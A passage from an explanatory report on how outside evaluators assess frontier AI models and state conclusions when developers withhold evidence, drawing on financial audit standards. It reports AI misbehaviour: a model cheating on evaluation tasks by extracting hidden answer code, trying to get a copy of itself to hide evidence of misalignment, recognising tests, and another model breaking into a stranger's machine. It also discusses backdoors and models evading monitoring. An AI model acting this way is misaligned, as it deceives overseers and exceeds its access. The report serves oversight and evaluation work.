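| Monitoring of internal use | Which incidents the developer has disclosed | Whether monitoring catches obvious misbehaviour | What monitoring misses |
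| Security of the weights | Whether the public interface leaks details of the model's design | Whether stolen weights have appeared in public | Whether somebody has stolen them and kept quiet |
| Training history | Whether the model can recite a published test | Whether leaked test questions have raised its scores | Which behaviour the training rewarded |
| The release decision | Who had the formal authority, if the developer has published this | Whether the company followed its own procedure | What evidence the decision-makers saw, and who objected |

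Evaluators can check much more if the developer has released the weights. They can download the model, run it on their own machines, train it further and examine its internals. They still can't find out how the developer trained it or who approved the release.

An evaluator who gets past a closed model's safeguards can prove it with a transcript. Judging how much the model's answer would help a criminal is harder. The answer may be wrong in a way that only a biologist would notice, or it may add nothing to what a search engine would find. A controlled trial comparing people who use the model with people who don't would provide better evidence, but few outsiders could afford one.

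A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a user to harm themselves, but not how often this happens, because only the developer knows how many similar conversations went well. Even the developer cannot see some uses. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's chief executive, asked about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

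Evidence about internal monitoring is mostly indirect. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI told it about incidents in which the model had misbehaved during internal use. METR found this fairly reassuring, because a company that catches and reports overt misbehaviour would probably also notice something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. But in one reported incident, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might simply have learned to avoid detection. It thinks ordinary tests before release can't settle whether they have, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems. If the number of reported incidents falls, an outsider therefore can't tell whether the models have improved or the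 monitoring has got worse.

Outsiders know even less about the security of the weights. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade it, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. Outsiders can check whether an interface exposes details such as a model's size, which researchers have worked out from the probabilities returned with each answer, but they can't check whether a spy could copy the whole model.

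Training sometimes leaves traces in a model's answers. If a model can continue a test question word for word from its opening, the question was probably in its training data. Evaluators can't tell from a model's answers whether the developer rewarded it for hiding its reasoning, so they ask for attestations about this.

Public documents can show who has the authority to stop a release, or that the developer has not said who does. The Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. It also objected that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. Neither observation shows what happened before any particular release, which an outsider could learn only from minutes, emails or a witness.

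### What deeper access adds

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each adding to the one before it. They believe these levels match three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer tells the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query it before release, with its filters on or off; read its chain of thought; try saved versions from earlier in training and a "helpful-only" version that has not learned to refuse | The system prompt and tools, which dangerous topics the training data included, claims about internal test results, how the safeguards work and perform |
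| AL2, "grey-box" | Train it further on the evaluator's own data; change how it selects its words; see the probability of each word; see how the filters respond | Detailed test methods, and the settings of the deployed system |
| AL3, "white-box" | Read and alter its internal states; train it towards any goal the evaluator chooses; test the filters separately from the model | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, the filters' thresholds, rules on staff access |

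At AL1, an evaluator can distinguish a model that can't answer a dangerous question from one that refuses to. A customer sees much the same thing in both cases. The helpful-only version doesn't refuse, so if it also fails, the model is more likely to lack the knowledge.

The further training that AL2 allows can bring out abilities that prompts alone do not, which gives a more reliable idea of what a determined user could do with the model. The probabilities make rare behaviour easier to detect. If a model would answer a certain question with a dangerous "yes" once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who could only ask the question repeatedly might need tens of thousands of attempts to notice, but one who can see the probabilities could see that rate after asking once.

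AL3 lets evaluators look for things that the model's answers may never reveal, such as deliberate underperformance or a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Most of the evidence that this works comes from models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed model.

One kind of access often can't replace another. A backdoor is very hard to find by asking questions, even for an evaluator who has read all the training data. Evaluators also need time to read the documents they are given, and Charnock and colleagues want them to have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3.

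Even at AL3, an evaluator would not learn who approved the release or whether anybody reads the monitor's alerts at night. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company, with four "AI Assurance Levels" that depend partly on how much the auditor has to take on trust. They describe the lowest level as the best current practice. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out deception by the company about anything important, but they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. For now, even an evaluator with good access has to trust the company to some extent.

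### Why passing a test proves less than failing one

Testers know a model can break into a computer if it does so during a test, but if it doesn't, lack of ability is only one of several possible explanations.

Elicitation may have been weak, and a team with better tools might succeed with the same model a week later. Or the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

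The public may also be using a different system from the one the testers saw. The developer may keep training the model during the 20 days of testing, or change its instructions, tools or filters after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An evaluator with a public account can repeat a small set of its tests every week, which may show that the system has changed but won't explain how.

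Tests can also miss dangerous behavior by chance. Suppose an evaluator tries 300 times to make a model do something dangerous and never succeeds. If the trials are independent and the model's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. For a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

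If a model doesn't fail in 300 trials, its true failure rate could be much lower than 1%, or even zero, but the trials can't establish this. A model that fails once in every 1,000 uses would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials, yet it would fail about 1,000 times in a million uses. When there are no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. To show that a model fails no more than once in a million uses, the evaluator would therefore need about three million trials without a failure.

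The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If the evaluator wrote only ten prompts and ran each 30 times, the 300 trials may provide little more evidence than ten would, and ten trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

Attackers increase the risk because they don't use a model at random. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and can then reuse or share the prompt that worked. An evaluator who reports a low failure rate for a safeguard should say whether the rate applies to ordinary users or to people trying to defeat it.

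A result that suggests a dangerous ability can also be misleading. A model may pass a test of dangerous knowledge because the answers were in its training data, or complete a difficult task by cheating. An evaluator should check how the model got its result before concluding that it has the ability.

### Three results for one model

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled human. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code that would reveal the hidden tests.

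| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6. A horizon of 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

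METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for a customer who wants to know whether the model will do the job. But this may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do, but finding and exploiting a flaw in a test is a real skill, and somebody worried about a model escaping its controls would want to know about it. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

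METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, because the model's abilities were probably not far beyond those of other leading models. METR based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. So although METR had run its own tests of the model, its conclusion depended partly on the developer's evidence.

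The figures also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected. An evaluator who checked only the final answers would have counted many of these attempts as successes, and might have reported a very large increase in ability. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. Evaluators who find cheating should publish the result under each scoring rule, as METR did, so that readers can see how much the choice of rule matters.

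### Do public ratings confuse good writing with safety?

Most people will never test a model themselves and may turn to ratings that compare developers. Three well-known ratings come from SaferAI (a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management), the Future of Life Institute, and AI Lab Watch (a website by Zach Stein-Perlman).

SaferAI rates what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

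Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect what a company does, and that they assessed whether commitments were present, not their quality. A company could therefore raise its score quickly by rewriting its framework, while a careful company that writes little down would score badly.

The scores are still useful because outsiders can't catch a company breaking a promise unless the promise is clear. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Comparing versions of a framework can also show, without access to a model, that a company has weakened a promise. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if they approached a dangerous threshold.

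The institute's index covers much more than frameworks. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that include safety benchmarks, lawsuits, military use and the treatment of whistleblowers. In July 2026 Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The evidence was mostly public, supplemented by a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted.

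Good writing can still raise a developer's grade in the index, though less than in a rating of frameworks alone. Meta got a C- for its safety framework and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, got a D-. In "current harms", the area that depends most on how the models and safeguards perform, Z.ai got a C- and Meta got a D-. Meta still got the higher overall grade, a D+ to Z.ai's D-. This may be fair if Meta's plans for future risks are better, but the overall grade would mislead a customer choosing between their current models.

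Some indicators have little to do with the safety of a company's models. One is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company might decline to endorse the call for reasons unrelated to how carefully it tests its models.

The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify individual companies' claims, has to assume that their official reports are true, and finds it hard to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. Its index also can't reflect incidents that nobody has discovered. By the time it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a stranger's machine, and nobody at Anthropic had noticed. The index may still have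 ranked the companies correctly, since the others could also have had undiscovered incidents.

AI Lab Watch assesses developers' overall efforts to prevent catastrophic risks. According to the Future of Life Institute, it was last updated in September 2025, so it does not cover the models or incidents of 2026.

If all three ratings favour the same company, this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the ratings are not fully independent. The institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence in the section on frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research in another section. The ratings are most useful for finding out what a company has promised and where it has said nothing. A hospital can't use them to determine whether a model is safe to connect to its patient records.

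### Tests that neither side can see

An evaluator that tests a closed model through the developer's interface has to send its confidential test questions to the developer's servers. If these questions end up in the training data, the next model may do well because it has seen them. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks for roughly half of 31 models. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but few developers would hand over the weights.

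In August 2026 Google announced a pilot meant to solve both problems. Google's paper *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the evaluators' prompts. Google's partners in the pilot included the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes audits of AI companies, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

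The method uses a "secure enclave", a protected part of a computer in which the hardware encrypts everything in memory. In principle, even the owner of the computer can't read what is inside. The chip also holds a secret key from the factory, with which it signs a "hash", a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anybody alters the software. An evaluation then works like this:

1. Either side starts the enclave. That side can switch it off, but has no other special power over it.
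2. Both sides request the signed fingerprint and compare it with the one they expect.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its prompts and test code.
4. Each side reviews and approves the other's code. Either may hide a secret passage if the software confirms that the passage uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
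5. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed on, and shuts down.

AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. The prompts came from a reserve set that belongs to MLCommons, an industry consortium, and no model had processed them before. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI's staff judged the answers and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. Singapore's institute ran a similar test with its own prompts on harmful content. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, had tried the method with Anthropic and the British institute in 2024, but only with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset.

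The report by Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, describes the method and gives no scores for the model. It also admits several gaps:

- Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of it or check it against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system and the expected fingerprints. But each build also requires a private signing key, so outsiders can't rebuild the system themselves and confirm that they get the same fingerprint.
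- Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint, so the evaluators had to trust Google at this step.
- The pilot used a single graphics processor. The largest models need many, and the method has yet to work on that scale.

These gaps matter more because, in the pilot, Google owned both the computers and the model under test. The usual argument for enclaves is that nobody can read the data unless the company that owns the computer conspires with the chipmaker. Evaluators normally have little reason to suspect this, because neither company has any interest in their prompts. The prompts in the pilot were probably much safer than they would have been with an ordinary account, but the evaluators still had to trust the company they were hiding them from. Running the test on another company's cloud, with a verifier that neither side controls, would be an obvious improvement.

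Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort, and put the extra computing at less than 5%. They also speculate that enclaves could make cybersecurity tests safer, because the enclave would halt if a model tampered with its surroundings. This might not have prevented the break-ins by Claude models, because a badly configured test environment still matches its fingerprint if nobody changes it.

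The method gives an evaluator without a safety case one less reason to distrust a good score, because the developer is much less likely to have trained the model on the questions. It does not address weak elicitation or models that recognise tests. It also does not establish that the weights Google uploaded were the ones its customers use. A developer could in principle run its public service in enclaves too, so that anyone could compare the two fingerprints, but nobody did this in the pilot.

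## How to state a conclusion when evidence is missing

Evaluators usually have to publish a conclusion after seeing only part of the evidence. Financial auditors often face the same problem and have standard wording for it. Their rules distinguish "we found something wrong" from "we could not find out", which readers of AI evaluations easily confuse.

### Qualified, adverse and disclaimed opinions

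International Standard on Auditing 705 (ISA 705) applies when an auditor cannot simply approve a company's accounts. The auditor chooses a type of opinion based on whether they found misstatements or lacked evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem could affect. The latest Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), covers financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026 and has the same types of opinion as the international text, IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*.

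| | Serious, but affects only part of the accounts | Serious and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain misstatements | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it extends beyond specific items, could affect a substantial proportion of the accounts, or concerns disclosures that readers need in order to understand the accounts.

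Suppose a company won't let its auditor count the stock in one of its ten warehouses. The auditor would probably give a qualified opinion, approving the accounts "except for the possible effects of" the missing count. If a fire has destroyed most of the company's records, the auditor disclaims, meaning it expresses no opinion. An adverse opinion means that the accounts do not give a fair picture. No amount of missing evidence can justify one, because the auditor needs evidence that the picture is unfair, such as records showing that most of the sales never happened.

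An auditor who cannot carry out one check must try others, and if those provide enough evidence, there is no scope limitation to report. If managers are blocking the check, the auditor asks them to stop, then tells the board. An auditor who still lacks evidence, where the possible effects are pervasive, should withdraw if that is practicable and legal, and otherwise disclaim an opinion. An auditor who leaves an Irish company must generally notify IAASA, the Irish audit regulator, within a month and give the reason. An AI evaluator who withdraws usually has nobody to notify, so the public may never learn that an evaluation began.

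Other rules in ISA 705 make the opinion harder to misread:

- The auditor must explain why it could not get the evidence.
- An auditor who disclaims must still report any other serious problems it knows about.
- A qualified opinion cannot use the phrase "subject to", which is not clear or forceful enough.
- An auditor who disclaims states that the company engaged it to audit the accounts, not that it audited them.
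- A report that disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot also approve a single item in them.

Under ISA 705, a financial auditor who is refused access qualifies or disclaims its opinion, but does not conclude that the accounts are wrong. The refusal may still make the auditor more worried about fraud or less willing to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues cite the standard as a precedent when they propose that AI auditors make "adverse inferences" if a company refuses access without adequate justification, but this goes further than the standard does. An AI evaluator's report can likewise state that a refusal makes an adequate safety case less likely to exist, but it should keep that statement separate from what the evaluator discovered about the model.

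### When managers won't sign

Auditors call attestations "written representations", and ISA 580 sets the rules for them. Under the New Zealand edition, XRB's *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), they are necessary evidence but never sufficient by themselves. Even when they are reliable, they do not reduce the amount of other evidence the auditor needs.

The text from AUASB, Australia's auditing standards board, requires managers to state in writing that they have fulfilled their responsibility for the accounts, given the auditor all the relevant information and access they agreed to, and recorded every transaction. If they refuse, or if the auditor doubts their integrity too much to rely on these statements, the auditor must disclaim an opinion. A disclaimer is automatic only for these statements. If managers refuse to sign any other statement, the auditor discusses it with them,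 reconsiders their integrity and decides how the refusal affects the opinion.

The rule is strict because an auditor can check every document they receive and still not know whether others exist. An older edition of the standard, in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, explains that the possible effects of this uncertainty are pervasive because they are not limited to particular items. AI evaluators have the same difficulty; the Hugging Face investigators, for example, initially worked from incomplete transcripts.

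The most valuable attestation to request from an AI developer may be, "We have shown you every result we know of that counts against this claim." If the developer refuses to sign this for all its models, the evaluator would be too harsh to disclaim a conclusion automatically. Company managers sign a standard letter to their auditors every year, so a refusal from them is extraordinary, but a developer that runs thousands of experiments may not know whether the statement is true. It should still be able to sign for one claim about one model after asking the relevant staff. If it refuses to do that, the evaluator should disclaim any conclusion that depends on the developer's evidence, but can keep those based on its own tests.

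### What carries over to AI

Auditing's distinction between bad evidence and missing evidence applies easily to safety cases, and its idea of a pervasive gap does too, if evaluators apply it to the structure of the argument. If a gap affects only part of what the developer claims, the evaluator can agree with the rest and give a qualified opinion, but if the developer's overall conclusion depends on the affected claim, the evaluator should normally disclaim, meaning decline to give an opinion.

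A financial auditor judges whether accounts are fair under a published set of rules, but AI evaluators have no comparable rules or agreed definition of "safe enough". Two evaluators could agree on all the evidence about a model and still reach opposite conclusions because one tolerates more risk. Evaluators therefore have to state their standard in each report, as Barrett's team did when it defined severe harm.

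Company law generally gives auditors a right to see a company's books, and a company that must have an audit cannot avoid it by obstructing the auditor. AI evaluators mostly have no such right and normally see only what the developer has agreed to show. If they applied ISA 705 strictly, most of their reports on a developer's overall safety would be disclaimers of opinion, and readers would learn very little from them.

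AI evaluators should probably break the auditing rule against approving one item while disclaiming an opinion on the whole, because an outsider's test of a single claim may be the only independent evidence anyone has. The rule is useful because praise for one part can make the rest seem more credible than it is. But ISA 705 itself lets an auditor approve a company's financial position while disclaiming an opinion on its results for the year. An AI evaluator could similarly put the overall disclaimer first and then report what it established about each claim.

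Evaluators also need wording for cases the auditors' categories do not cover, where the developer is probably right but has not shown it. METR (2026) handled this well in its summary of the automated R&D review. It agreed that the risk was very low but added, in the same sentence, "we think the evidence presented in the report is inadequate to establish this".

### AI Assurance Levels

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose show how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions.

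| Level | What the auditor gets | A conclusion it could support | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal information and written statements | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practices that differ from the documents; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
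| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to important systems; safety cases, sample logs and decision records; interviews across several teams | The auditor reproduced the company's capability tests, and the company followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Extremely sophisticated deception; tampering with hardware before the company receives it |
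| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access; logs that reveal tampering; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | The company has obeyed agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in cryptography |

Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year.

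Missing documentation limits the assurance level an evaluator can claim. At AAL-2, auditors read unredacted safety cases and verify most or all of their contents. An evaluator who never sees the safety case could hardly claim more than AAL-1, however long it tests the model.

An audit's level, such as AAL-2, describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, not how safe the system is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a developer that advertises an "AAL-2 audit" without quoting the conclusion hasn't disclosed what the auditor found.

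A single level can also hide large differences between conclusions. An evaluator might spend months inside a company's monitoring team but know about its security only from a signed statement. It would be clearer to give a level for each main conclusion and state the assumptions behind it. At AAL-2, for instance, auditors assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. These assumptions should appear next to the conclusion because some readers may not share the auditor's trust in the company.

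### Can an evaluator say that nothing important is missing?

Readers who can't see the evidence want the evaluator to assure them that nothing important was left out. Whether the evaluator can do so depends on who made the omissions.

In its updated review of Anthropic's R&D section, METR stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing from the review, which METR knew because it had written the text. METR also stated that Anthropic's summaries of the staff survey and of its monitoring for faster AI progress were "generally consistent" with what Anthropic had told it in correspondence. This second statement is weaker because Anthropic chose what to send. METR had seen only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees who first gave higher answers, so on that point it could only compare one summary with another.

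METR's Frontier Risk Report raises the same problem for four companies. METR wrote private reports before the public one, so it can compare them and judge whether the details left out of the public one would change a reader's view. Readers who trust METR's judgement have good reason to accept such a comparison, although they can't repeat it. But the comparison can't cover evidence that a company never gave METR.

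An evaluator should address information removed from the report separately from evidence the company may never have shared. For example, the evaluator could write, "Nothing that we or the company removed from this report would change our conclusions. We do not know whether the company has relevant evidence that it did not show us." Both statements are needed because the first could be justified even if the company had withheld its worst results from the evaluator.

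### One model, five states of documentation

Tarnwell, an invented developer, wants to release a model to the public. It claims that the model will not give anyone meaningful help in attacking an electricity grid, because filters block dangerous requests, whether typed or hidden in uploaded images. An outside evaluator with an ordinary account has spent three weeks trying to get typed requests past the filters and has obtained nothing useful for an attack. Tarnwell's board has decided to delay the release until an outside evaluator agrees with the safety case, and to switch off any feature that the agreement does not cover.

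| State of the safety case | What the evaluator may publish | What would overstate | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | "We read the whole safety case and checked the evidence for its main claims. We agree with its conclusion for this version of the model and filters." | "The model is safe." | The board can release the model |
| Redacted: the results of the image tests are missing | "Except for the possible effects of the redacted image tests, we agree with the conclusion." | "We agree with the conclusion, subject to minor redactions." | The board can release the model without image uploads |
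| Summarised | "We saw only a summary and could not examine the tests behind it. We express no opinion on whether the filters are adequate." | "We reviewed the safety case and found no problems." | Delay until an evaluator can examine the tests |
| Refused | "Tarnwell confirmed that it has a safety case and declined to show it to us. We express no opinion on whether the filters are adequate." | "Tarnwell is hiding a dangerous model." | Delay, which could be short because the document already exists |
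| Never written | "Tarnwell told us that it has no written safety case. It has not justified this release, and we do not know whether the filters are adequate." | "The model is unsafe." | Delay, probably for longer, because somebody has to write the safety case first |

The qualified opinion is appropriate for the redacted safety case because the board can switch off image uploads. If Tarnwell had also redacted the results for typed requests, the evaluator would have only its own three weeks of attempts to rely on. It should then disclaim an opinion, because a skilled attacker might try for much longer.

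If Tarnwell never wrote a safety case, the evaluator can state as fact that Tarnwell has not set out a justification. The filters may still be excellent, so the evaluator says that it cannot judge them. If Tarnwell doesn't reply, the evaluator should report only when it asked and that it received no answer.

An evaluator that declines to give a conclusion should still publish its own test results. It could write, "In 400 typed attempts over three weeks, two experienced testers obtained no meaningful help." These results should appear below the disclaimer so that nobody mistakes them for the main conclusion.

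A bad test result can disprove a safety claim without any documentation. If the testers had obtained a workable plan for attacking a grid, the evaluator could have reported that Tarnwell's claim was false, whether the safety case was complete, secret or nonexistent.

### The list every report needs

Every report should list what the evaluator requested, what it received, what the developer refused, and which conclusions depend on each item. Favourable reports need the list as much as critical ones. For Tarnwell's redacted safety case, it might look like this:

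| Requested | Received | Refused, with the reason given | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety case | Everything except the image results | See below | Every conclusion |
| Tests of typed requests | All results, and 200 transcripts that the evaluator chose | Nothing | The conclusion that the filters block typed requests |
| Tests of uploaded images | Nothing | All of it, because the results would show attackers which images get through | The evaluator reached no conclusion about images |
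| A statement that Tarnwell has disclosed every known failure of the filters | A signed statement covering the current version | A statement about earlier versions, with no reason given | The evaluator's confidence that the results for typed requests are complete |

Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit reports to describe what the auditor excluded and why, for example because it lacked resources or because the company denied access. Evaluators should separate these two reasons. If an evaluator never requested the image tests because it had no time to read them, Tarnwell is not to blame for their absence from the report.

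### Does a disclaimer let a silent developer escape?

A developer that discloses nothing may well be happier with its report than one that discloses everything, because it gets only a short paragraph stating that the evaluator has no opinion, while full disclosure may lead to 20 pages of criticism.

Hong Kong's stock market has had this problem. Charltons' *HKEx to Suspend Listed Issuers for Audit Disclaimers and Adverse Opinions*, a law firm's newsletter, reports that 19 listed companies had received disclaimers for at least three years in a row. HKEX (2019), which runs the stock exchange, had by then proposed a rule under which it would normally suspend trading in a company's shares after a disclaimer or an adverse opinion. The rule, now in force, keeps the meaning of a disclaimer the same but makes it hard for companies to ignore one. According to *Analysis of Listed Entities Suspended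 from Trading* (2024), by Hong Kong's audit regulator, AFRC, the suspension lasts until the company has resolved the problems behind the opinion, and the exchange can remove a company from its main board after 18 months of suspension.

An AI evaluator can reduce the advantage a developer gains from silence by naming the developer, the document it refused to provide and the reason it gave. The people who make decisions about the model have to remove the rest. Tarnwell's board did this by making delay the default, so that a disclaimer stopped the release just as an adverse opinion would have. A hospital or an insurer could adopt a similar rule. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits at a specified assurance level before they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

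This answers the objection only where someone adopts such a default. No stock exchange can suspend a model, and a developer with many less demanding customers may accept losing one hospital as a customer.

A strict default also gives companies a reason to look for a more lenient auditor. AFRC examined 59 companies that the exchange had suspended for publishing their 2022 results late. Twenty then changed auditors, including 14 that moved from a larger firm to a smaller one, and AFRC lists "opinion shopping" among its concerns. An AI evaluator's report should therefore name any known earlier evaluators who withdrew or were dismissed by the developer.

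Exceptions also need scrutiny. Hong Kong does not suspend trading if an auditor's disclaimer of opinion concerns only whether the company can stay in business, and the AFRC found that auditors often did not explain these disclaimers adequately. If a government's rule for AI made an exception for documents withheld on security grounds, developers would probably cite security more often to withhold documents.

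AFRC also warns auditors not to overuse disclaimers to reduce their own risk. AI evaluators face the same temptation, because "no opinion" is hard to prove wrong and offends the developer less than criticism does. An evaluator that can settle a question with an available test should run the test or admit that it chose not to.

### When a limited review becomes an endorsement

Conversely, a developer may present a limited review as approval. Tarnwell might receive a disclaimer and announce that "independent experts spent three weeks testing our model". The statement would be true, but most readers would assume the experts were satisfied.

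Readers outside finance may be even more likely to misunderstand auditors' terms. To many people, "qualified" means competent and a "disclaimer" is the small print in an advertisement. AI evaluators should use headings that readers can understand without training, such as "We agree, except about image uploads" or "We could not reach a conclusion".

It also helps to put the conclusion and its main limitation in the same sentence, as METR did. A company can still quote only half of it, but anyone who looks up the original will immediately see what was left out.

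The contract can also require the developer to quote the opinion in full whenever it mentions the evaluation, and allow the evaluator to publicly correct misleading quotations. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish its own summary of an audit if the auditor attests that the summary is fair.

When a developer withholds evidence, an AI evaluator should usually stay and publish a disclaimer, provided that the developer cannot remove it. If the developer insists on the power to remove it, the evaluator should turn down the work. Refusing all limited reviews would keep anyone from misusing the evaluator's name, but the public would lose both its test results and its account of what the developer refused. ISA 705 seems to support refusing, because it says auditors should withdraw where they can when managers block evidence whose absence could have pervasive effects. But a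 listed company whose auditor withdraws normally has to find another, while an AI developer can usually carry on without an evaluator.
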